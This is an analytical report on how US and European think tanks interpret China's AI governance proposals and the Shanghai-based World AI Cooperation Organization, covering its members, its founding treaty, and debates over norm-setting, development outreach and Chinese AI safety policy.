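# How US and Western think tanks judge China's AI governance initiatives and the World AI Cooperation Organization

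## What China has proposed, from the 2023 initiative to the Shanghai organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, founded it on 16 July 2026. It is the most concrete product so far of a diplomatic effort that began in October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a set of principles called the Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI). Analysts at research institutes in the United States and Europe disagree about the purpose of this effort. Some treat it mainly as a contribution to AI safety, some as an attempt to write rules that other countries will have to accept, and others as an offer to the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). They also disagree about whether Washington should engage with it at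 all. The main texts in these arguments are the GAIGI, a thirteen-point Action Plan from July 2025, and WAICO's founding agreement.

### The 2023 initiative

Xi announced the GAIGI on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a summit for countries that take part in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. It is a short statement of principles that sets no deadlines and commits no money. China still treats it as its basic position, and in November 2025 sent the text to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution to a debate on AI (China 2025). In the opening paragraphs, China calls on states to give equal weight to development and to *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". English translators have to pick one, so the same clause can seem to be about AI safety in one version and national security in another.

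Under the sovereignty clause, states that supply AI products and services abroad should obey local law and "respect other countries' national sovereignty", as quoted in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. Another clause rejects technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures" and exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. That description fits US export controls on advanced chips rather well, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi spoke.

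In the initiative, China proposed a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. It called on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and said AI should always remain under human control. It urged restraint in military uses and joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. China promised developing countries a greater voice in AI governance and help in closing the gap with richer states. It also backed holding talks within the United Nations on a new international institution to govern AI.

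### From principles to an organization

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity building, meaning the training, infrastructure and technical help that let a country use and govern AI itself. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, an informal circle of UN member states co-chaired by China and Zambia, followed in December 2024. Neither the resolution nor the group created any obligations.

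Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li presented it as a way to support "open, inclusive and equitable" development and governance. The conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the full plan, whose preamble describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks.

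The plan turns the GAIGI's principles into areas of work. Its thirteen points are:

1. seizing the opportunities of AI together
2. innovation
3. the use of AI across industries
4. digital infrastructure
5. an open innovation ecosystem
6. the supply of high-quality data
7. energy and the environment
8. agreement on standards and norms
9. early adoption by the public sector
10. safety governance
11. carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of 2024
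12. international cooperation on capacity building
13. a governance model open to many kinds of participants

One of the plan's thirteen points covers safety in some detail, including risk testing, sharing information about threats and research on making AI systems easier to interpret. Most of the others are about development. No point is devoted to sovereignty, but respect for it is one of the six guiding principles that Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) list from the plan's Chinese text in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The other five are that AI should serve people, support development, stay safe and under control, be fair to all countries and grow through open cooperation.

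Xi himself promoted the proposal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025 (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). He said countries could use the organization to work together on governance rules and make AI a public good for the international community. By June 2026, official arguments put more emphasis on demand from poorer countries. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, described WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. No country had yet publicly committed to joining. The first formal announcements of membership came with the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters.

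### Who signed, and what Xi promised them

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, the eve of that year's WAIC. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists among those attending deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, a Kremlin deputy chief of staff, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended. In a speech the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the GAIGI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Hárs's *WAICO emerges* (2026) points out that Guterres stopped short of an explicit endorsement in that speech.

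The fullest list of members comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written by a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The 29 founders were:

- **Asia, with Russia:** China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Oman
- **Africa:** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
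- **Latin America:** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Belarus and Serbia

Eight more states signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. The Next Web was reporting 38 signatories by mid-August, and China's Foreign Ministry gave the same figure on 9 November 2026, the latest count available. None of these accounts identifies the thirty-eighth country.

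The United States did not sign, and neither did any EU member state, Japan, South Korea, Australia or New Zealand. India's absence was less expected, because India belongs to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies in which China has promoted its views on AI governance. Hárs attributes it partly to Pakistan's membership in the new organization. Two other BRICS members, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, are also missing from SESEC's list. In Southeast Asia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand did not join, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference. Ten of Africa's 55 states signed on the first day, which Hárs considers low given China's influence there.

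SESEC cites a Chinese exchange center's estimate that the 37 members account for nearly half of the world's population. That looks high, because their national populations add up to roughly 3.3 billion people, or about 40 percent of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

Xi's speech on 17 July contained the offers most likely to interest these governments. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. He also promised AI application centers with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. In the same speech, he called for keeping AI "always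 under human control". China made the pledges in its own name, and the official account neither assigns them to WAICO nor limits them to its members. Spread over five years and more than a hundred developing countries, 5,000 places come to fewer than ten per country per year. "Training and seminar programs" could mean anything from a degree to a week-long course.

### What the founding agreement provides

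The agreement was not public when Hárs wrote two days after the signing, but it came out later, and SESEC cites a copy on the policy site Digital Watch. In August, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, went through it article by article.

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization. Caixin Global points out that it is outside the UN system. Its members nevertheless commit to the purposes of the UN Charter. In 2023, by contrast, China wanted talks on a new institution to take place inside the UN. The agreement partly reduces this separation by making convergence with the UN's own AI process one of WAICO's functions. That process now has two bodies, a scientific panel and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Magliveras thinks neither body can lead to binding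 law.

Article 2 sets out four purposes. Members are to make AI available to all, build a fair and non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrow the AI divide, and address risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. Article 3 confines the organization to civilian AI, so it does not cover military restraint, which the GAIGI did. The functions it lists are mostly practical: matching countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, capacity building, scientific cooperation and open-source development. They also include aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Xi used almost the same words in his speech the next day. Magliveras describes no duty to test AI systems, no power of inspection and no penalty for members that ignore a standard.

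The World AI Cooperation Organization has two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat. Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. The Council decides by consensus where it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for China. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and a decision needs 14 votes if 20 members vote, not 13 as he calculates. If 38 states ratify, the quorum rises to 26 and the votes needed at quorum to 18.

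Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. The Council may adjust a country's contribution for its level of development. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It may also earn revenue from joint projects. A member can leave on one year's notice.

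The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that a three-member WAICO could reach its quorum with two states present, and claims that a single vote could then carry a decision. That would be true only if the other state abstained and the Council did not count abstentions.

*China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify, but he still spoke of preparing the organization and getting it running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). If China was also the only state to have ratified by then, WAICO needed two more ratifications to exist legally, and the figure of 38 members is a count of signatures. The Next Web had reported in August that the secretariat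 was already in place in Shanghai, which seems to conflict with the spokesman's account unless it meant a preparatory office. No announcement of a secretary-general, a budget or a work programme had surfaced by early December 2026.

### The clauses side by side

| Text | Safety | Development | Sovereignty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIGI (October 2023) | Testing by level of risk; human control; action against criminal and terrorist misuse; military restraint | Help and a greater voice for developing countries | Respect for other states' sovereignty and laws; no interference through AI; no exclusive groups or coercive measures |
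| Action Plan (July 2025) | Safety and controllability as a principle; one point of thirteen, with risk testing and shared threat information | Most of the thirteen points, from infrastructure and data to capacity building | Respect for sovereignty as a principle, with no point of its own |
| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | Joint action on risks; promotion of safe and trustworthy AI; civilian AI only | Narrowing the AI divide; capacity building; matching supply with demand; open source | Membership open to any state; a non-discriminatory environment for AI development |

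Some clauses would fit in more than one column. The objection to exclusive groups, for example, protects a state's freedom to choose its suppliers, but it is also a demand for access to chips. The table omits technical standards because they can serve any of the three aims, depending on their content. The safety column gets less specific from top to bottom, partly because a founding treaty usually leaves the detail to the body it creates.

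### WAICO among the existing bodies

Guey and colleagues, four of whose five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, tried to place WAICO on a map of AI governance. They wrote in June 2026, a month before the founding, and so had only the proposal to go on. They coded fifteen institutions and documents, among them the EU's AI Act, the principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose members commit themselves to human rights and democratic values. One scale runs from closed clubs to universal membership. The other is an index of what each text emphasizes, with each theme scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

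orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

On this index, WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2, with the UN's dialogue and scientific panel at zero. Several texts from developing countries scored close to WAICO, but they belong to regional bodies or clubs. Only WAICO and the GAIGI combined universal membership with a clear lean toward sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a position no existing organization holds, and that it fits best as a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere.

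The finding about membership is better supported than the one about orientation. Three themes add to the index and two subtract from it, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1. A text can score +2, as WAICO's does, by giving full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety and none to rights, so the score is not evidence that China neglected safety. Guey and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and that they did not formally check whether other coders would give the same scores.

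They made three predictions that can initially be checked against the organization's founding. They expected mostly developing countries to join, and they did. They expected no political test for entry, and the agreement contains none, although the Council still has to approve each applicant. They also expected little overlap with GPAI, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

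## A bid to shape the rules, or outreach to developing countries

Analysts who see WAICO as a political project emphasize its role in aligning governance rules and technical standards, while those who see it as a development programme emphasize its work training people and matching countries with technology. Most accept that China is doing some of both. They disagree mainly about whether training courses and cheap models will eventually change what governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America vote for.

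### The case for a bid to shape norms

Arindrajit Basu's *China's Pivot on Global AI* gives the fullest version of the political reading. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the essay on 21 May 2026, two months before the organization's founding. Basu is a doctoral researcher at Leiden University and a consultant to the UN Development Programme. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so the view is his own.

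Basu writes that China used to sell equipment rather than argue about principles. Through the Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road, Chinese companies supplied 5G networks and facial recognition systems on several continents, often more cheaply than Western rivals. This gave Beijing some leverage over how countries ran the equipment and which technical standards they used. Basu thinks China is now also trying to influence which principles and practices other states treat as normal. In his account, the norms it wants are those of the Communist Party at home, which put state control ahead of individual liberty. He calls the exports and the diplomacy "two sides of the same coin" because the exports build China's material power and the diplomacy makes its approach look legitimate.

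Basu uses the history of cyber diplomacy to show that norms can shift. In the 1990s, American diplomats promoted a lightly regulated internet with "multi-stakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups take part alongside governments. China had to tolerate those norms abroad, but at home it built the Great Firewall to censor foreign content. Few other countries copied it at first. Since then, Iran, Russia and democracies such as India and Indonesia have turned to internet shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance. Basu concedes that domestic politics explain most of this, rather than imitation of China. But he argues that the liberal norm still weakened, which gave authoritarian governments an opening to challenge it. The debate on governing AI is much newer, and he thinks China has already laid the groundwork for steering it.

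Basu expected China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI questions and then coordinate positions in UN negotiations. He also expected it to expand the AI cooperation centers that China has set up with the BRICS countries and with Laos. His main evidence is the Chinese-drafted UN resolution of 2024 and the Group of Friends, which he counts at eighty countries and UN entities. He writes that the group tabled the resolution, but the group formed five months later. He also considers the American retreat important. The State Department has cut its cyber diplomacy staff, and in early 2026 the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which worked on digital rights and cyber training respectively.

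James Kynge came to a similar view after the founding, in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, which Chatham House published on 13 August 2026. He argues that Beijing's overtures on governance "would lack traction" without Chinese models that people abroad want to use. Just before the Shanghai conference opened, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Kynge has no doubt that China means to win over the Global South and set international rules with its help. He also reports, from a private conversation with a Chinese official, that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly. He counts all 29 founders as Global South countries, which is a stretch for Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

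Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, makes a more modest claim that is harder to refute. He argues that institutions gradually settle what counts as best practice through the routine work of convening governments, training officials and setting technical standards. WAICO therefore only has to make Chinese approaches familiar enough that its members promote them in more influential forums, and does not have to displace any existing body. Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. His comment appears in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of short comments that CEIAS, an Asian studies institute in Bratislava, published on 4 August 2026.

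The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington institute, published a more tentative assessment on 13 August. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, says Beijing is increasingly confident about offering the world, and the Global South in particular, an alternative to a Western-led order. She adds that little is known about WAICO itself. As a sign that the pitch is working, she cites the conference's online audience, which its organizers say grew from about 253 million in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024. This is weak evidence, because people watching a technology conference doesn't commit their governments to anything, and the figures end a year before China proposed the organization.

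The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, published in 2025 when WAICO was only a proposal, collects six of its experts' comparisons of China's Action Plan with the American one released three days earlier. Most of the six leaned towards seeing China's plan as a bid to shape the rules. Graham Brookie wrote that China ultimately wants to replace the current order with one centered on state control. Kenton Thibaut wrote that China has patiently built coalitions of developing countries that vote its way in UN bodies, and that Huawei sells governments an "AI in a Box" package, often with financing and with training that promotes Chinese approaches to governance. Trisha Ray suggested that China might soon produce an "ICANN for AI", referring to the American-based body that coordinates the internet's domain names. China and other large emerging economies long objected to US control over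 ICANN. The comparison overstates WAICO's role, because WAICO manages nothing comparable to the domain name system, which every internet user depends on. The Atlantic Council does not appear to have devoted a piece to WAICO since its founding, and the Stimson Center appears to have published nothing on either the plan or the organization.

### The case for a development programme, or a display

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, describes WAICO in the same collection as an "institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs bilaterally, mainly with developing countries. She thinks most commentators are wrong to start by treating it as a norm-setting body. She adds that WAICO's vagueness is typical of the initiatives China has announced in recent years.

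The record of China's training work supports her. China Daily (2025) reported that China's third Workshop on AI Capacity Building opened in Beijing in October 2025, nine months before WAICO had any members. The Foreign Ministry presented the workshops as carrying out the 2024 UN resolution and a Chinese capacity-building plan. A year later, China released a progress report on that plan. When reporters asked about it, the ministry's spokesman responded with an invitation to join WAICO, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). In November he said the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, as 曹 and 孙 reported. The older programme and the new organization seem to be merging, at least in how officials describe them.

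On 17 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, published an eight-point plan for AI cooperation and development. The plan does not name WAICO, but *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026), from Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If Trivium is right, WAICO's agenda is mostly economic, which fits the view of WAICO as outreach to developing countries. But China would also have written that agenda alone, and published it one day after 28 other governments signed up to a Council that is supposed to make the decisions.

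On 23 July, a week after the signing, the Brookings Institution in Washington hosted a dialogue of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, where speakers gave a harsher version of the second reading. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they described WAICO as more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, with few high-level signatories, no Western participants and few African ones. One participant also suggested that China has built capacity abroad more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises.

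These remarks are anonymous under the meeting's rules and are not Brookings' position. Tanner and colleagues wrote in the briefing they circulated beforehand that China has ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, a view closer to Basu's.

Blablová also thinks the project has political aims. She expects WAICO to give China more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and channels for deploying Chinese AI. Unlike Basu, she thinks norms might spread through infrastructure and models rather than through documents. If so, observers would learn more about the spread of norms from a ministry's choice of software than from anything WAICO's Council declares.

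### From training courses to UN votes

Both camps describe roughly the same chain of events. China supplies training and cheap models. The countries that use them come to depend on China, or simply think better of it. Their governments then adopt shared positions, which shape UN votes and technical standards. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

Chinese AI models are already widely available. Kynge cites a press report that Alibaba's Qwen models have reached nearly one billion cumulative downloads. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the Brussels institute Bruegel, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants to make open-weight systems the global default, especially in countries where cost matters more than small gains in benchmark scores. Participants in the Brookings dialogue said several firms were already turning to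 Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford. Download totals don't show who uses a model or where. They also have little to do with WAICO, since Chinese companies released these models before the organization existed and non-members can download them too.

Think tanks also warn that countries could become dependent on Chinese technology, an argument that is stronger for hardware than for models. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road*, published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in February 2026, argues that Chinese firms increasingly sell networks, data centers, applications and governance frameworks as a bundle. Because the parts work together, a government that buys one layer has a reason to buy the next from the same supplier, and leaving becomes more expensive each time. Vaknin extends the argument to models in *WAICO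 and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies in August 2026. As developers build applications on Chinese models and train staff to use them, switching becomes more expensive. Vaknin sees WAICO as a mechanism for spreading Chinese technology rather than an end in itself. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, goes furthest, warning in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that the result could be "far more consequential" than the debt trap he associates with the Belt and Road.

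A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it if relations with China deteriorate, and can also retrain or replace it. Vaknin accepts that open weights remove some of the dependence. García Herrero points out that when anyone can use the weights, no supplier can charge a lasting premium, which leaves Chinese labs with wide adoption and very little profit. Basu worries that a Chinese model might censor material on topics such as the right to protest, wherever the model runs. The worry is reasonable for a ministry without the staff to modify a model, though he presents it as a possibility, not a documented case. Neither Basu nor Vaknin gives an example of China using a country's reliance on its AI to extract a political concession.

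China may not keep its best models open, either. Kynge cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October), thinks the most powerful Chinese models will probably not stay free to download. Kynge expects restrictions to make the models less popular. Restrictions would also strengthen the dependence argument, because the remaining users would have to reach the models through a Chinese company's servers, and Beijing could order that company to cut them off.

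Goodwill is the other possible route, and US actions have made it easier for China. Blablová mentions Washington's rapidly changing rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models and suggests that China may now look like the more predictable partner. Participants in the Brookings dialogue saw similar unease among US partners. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the US-led group for securing supply chains in chips, AI and critical minerals, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

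There is some evidence of shared positions, but it is hard to say who is influencing whom. Five months before the World AI Cooperation Organization was founded, DFRLab saw visible alignment with China on AI governance among partners including Saudi Arabia, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Cuba. The later signatures are a rough test of that alignment. Ethiopia and Cuba were founders, and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Saudi Arabia and Nigeria are not among the 37 signatories named in official and press accounts, so alignment with China at the UN evidently does not guarantee that a country will sign.

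Before the Global Dialogue met in July 2026, the UN held six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. This is the best single piece of evidence for reading China's initiatives as outreach to developing countries, because it suggests that China is offering governments something they already want. However, Tanner and colleagues do not separate rich governments from poor ones. Governments that want capacity building also may not want state control of information, and Basu's argument depends on their accepting both.

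Some developing countries might align with China on AI governance. Iria Puyosa, another Atlantic Council contributor, noted that the Action Plan's emphasis on sovereignty and secure data flows suits demands that African and BRICS governments already make. She expected this emphasis to strengthen support for a state-centered model among the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. She also noted that digital rights organizations in Africa and Latin America often oppose Chinese-influenced data rules because they fear surveillance. Basu thinks full alignment is unlikely, since a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy did not produce it.

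There is almost no evidence on the last step, votes and standards. The 2024 resolution passed by consensus, so no government had to choose a side, and WAICO's Council cannot coordinate anyone until the agreement enters into force. The next obvious occasion to look for evidence is the second session of the UN Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. On standards, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, predicted in May that the spread of Beijing's approach would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and raise costs for American ones. They may be right, but China does not need a new organization to spread its approach. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy used a UN agency's summit in Geneva to launch an initiative for pooling organizations' tools for evaluating AI models.

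### Checking the claims against the signatures

Reuters counted ten African countries among the 29 founders (*29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, AsiaOne, 2026). That is more than a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's states, so the Brookings speakers were right that there were few African members only by the second measure. Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, which CCTV News lists among the countries that signed on 31 July, have since brought the number to thirteen.

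Whether the complaint about rank is fair depends on what counts as senior. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, which is fairly senior for a technology agreement, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names no president or prime minister among the signatories. Ranks varied more in the eight later signings. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) covers five of them, in which ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, ambassadors for Iran and Sudan, and a chargé d'affaires for Vietnam.

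WAICO still has no public budget or work programme, so the criticism that it offers no clear commitments has held up better. Vaknin compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another international body that China founded and hosts, but the bank had capital to lend from the start. He thinks it is too early to say whether WAICO will matter, but he advises Israel, which joined the bank in 2015, to stay out of WAICO, partly to avoid friction with Washington.

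Basu was right when he wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing, but eight weeks later 29 states had signed the WAICO agreement. The signings support his main argument, because the caucus he predicted now has potential members. They do less to weaken his doubts about full alignment. Membership requires little of countries, yet only about a quarter as many have signed up to WAICO as co-sponsored the UN resolution in 2024. Some signatories are also keeping their options open. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

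## How much AI safety the proposals contain

WAICO's members promise to address AI risks together, but the founding agreement does not require any of them to test an AI system. For now, a serious Chinese safety agenda would have to exist in China's own rules, standards committees and laboratories. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who co-direct the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, have studied these closely. Sheehan appears to have published no assessment of WAICO. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) discussed Chinese safety policy a week after the founding but did not mention the organization.

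Part of the difficulty is that *anquan* is ambiguous, so Chinese officials who promise safety may mean any of three things. One is content control, or keeping AI systems from producing material the Communist Party considers politically dangerous. Another is preventing misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological and chemical weapons. The third is preventing loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. Western researchers who talk about catastrophic risks from AI usually mean misuse and loss of control.

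### How the worry reached the leadership

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) traces concern about losing control of AI from Chinese scientists to the party leadership. In 2021 Wen Gao, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper about AI systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. He and his co-authors expected a catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. Gao's opinion mattered because he sat on government advisory bodies and had led a Politburo study session on AI. The same year, an expert committee at the science ministry called for keeping AI "always under human control". Xi put almost the same words into the GAIGI in October 2023, and Sheehan treats this as the moment the top leadership endorsed the principle.

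In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. They put the call in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though official commentaries disagreed about which ones. He was cautious about how much the call would change. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and the leadership was at least as worried about falling behind the United States.

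### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In February 2025 a group of well-connected Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's version of the AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described it in detail that June, a month before China proposed WAICO.

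CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. The main figures are:

- Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize
- Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet
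- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who announced the association in Paris although its website does not mention her

At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Fu says CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government gave it. They suggest it was the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that later published the eight-point cooperation plan. They found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China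 in talks with foreign counterparts. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

Singer and colleagues believe the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, and that the party backed them mostly because it wanted a place in the international discussion. They proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early test of whether top leaders would make concrete safety commitments. At that conference, China proposed WAICO and issued an Action Plan. Only one of the plan's thirteen points was about safety, which suggests that the experts still had limited influence on Chinese diplomacy.

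### What Xi said, and what regulators mean

Xi said more about risk at WAIC on 17 July 2026. Soon afterwards, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published several specialists' comments on the speech in its *Forum*. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points out that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" (*shikong*). He had raised the problem in January when discussing future technologies in general, but she knows of no earlier time he applied it to AI specifically.

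Arcesati doubts that Xi meant alignment risk, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that took a broader view of human control, including the preservation of human judgment and power. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks could mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves, but she considers the evidence unclear.

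Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more struck by the prominence Xi gave safety in the speech, which called for early warning of risks. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or give it a dutiful mention. Lu thinks the progress of Chinese models explains the change. While they lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. As the models approach the frontier, China has more reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is sincere. Singer and Sheehan (2025) had already argued in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with its view of its own technological and economic strength.

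Some of Xi's language was not new. The Politburo had called for risk warning and emergency response systems for AI in April 2025. TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety, also distinguishes "inherent" from "secondary" risks in its guidance. Secondary risks include effects on jobs and ethics, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on Chinese television (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Xi was therefore probably borrowing the committee's vocabulary, which would be fairly good evidence that the technical experts' work reaches his speechwriters but only weak evidence that he fears misaligned AI.

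Alvin Wang Graylin heard a much less encouraging account from people at the conference, which he describes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society Center for China Analysis). Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to biological or chemical misuse. Chinese AI companies treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave little priority to loss of control over AI, although some safety institutes were taking more interest in it.

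Graylin's contacts are anonymous, so others cannot check what they said. But his account does not really contradict the readings of the speech, because Xi was describing what China should worry about, while the contacts were describing what officials and companies currently spend their time on.

### What the rules require

China's binding AI rules are mostly about content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, say the core driver of those rules is control over politically sensitive material. Regulators began with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 they required providers of generative AI to carry out safety evaluations, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. Developers must also register their models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards due to take effect that November that define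 violations of "core socialist values", including tests of whether a model recognizes that advocating human rights can threaten state power. Rules on labeling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors led to more enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

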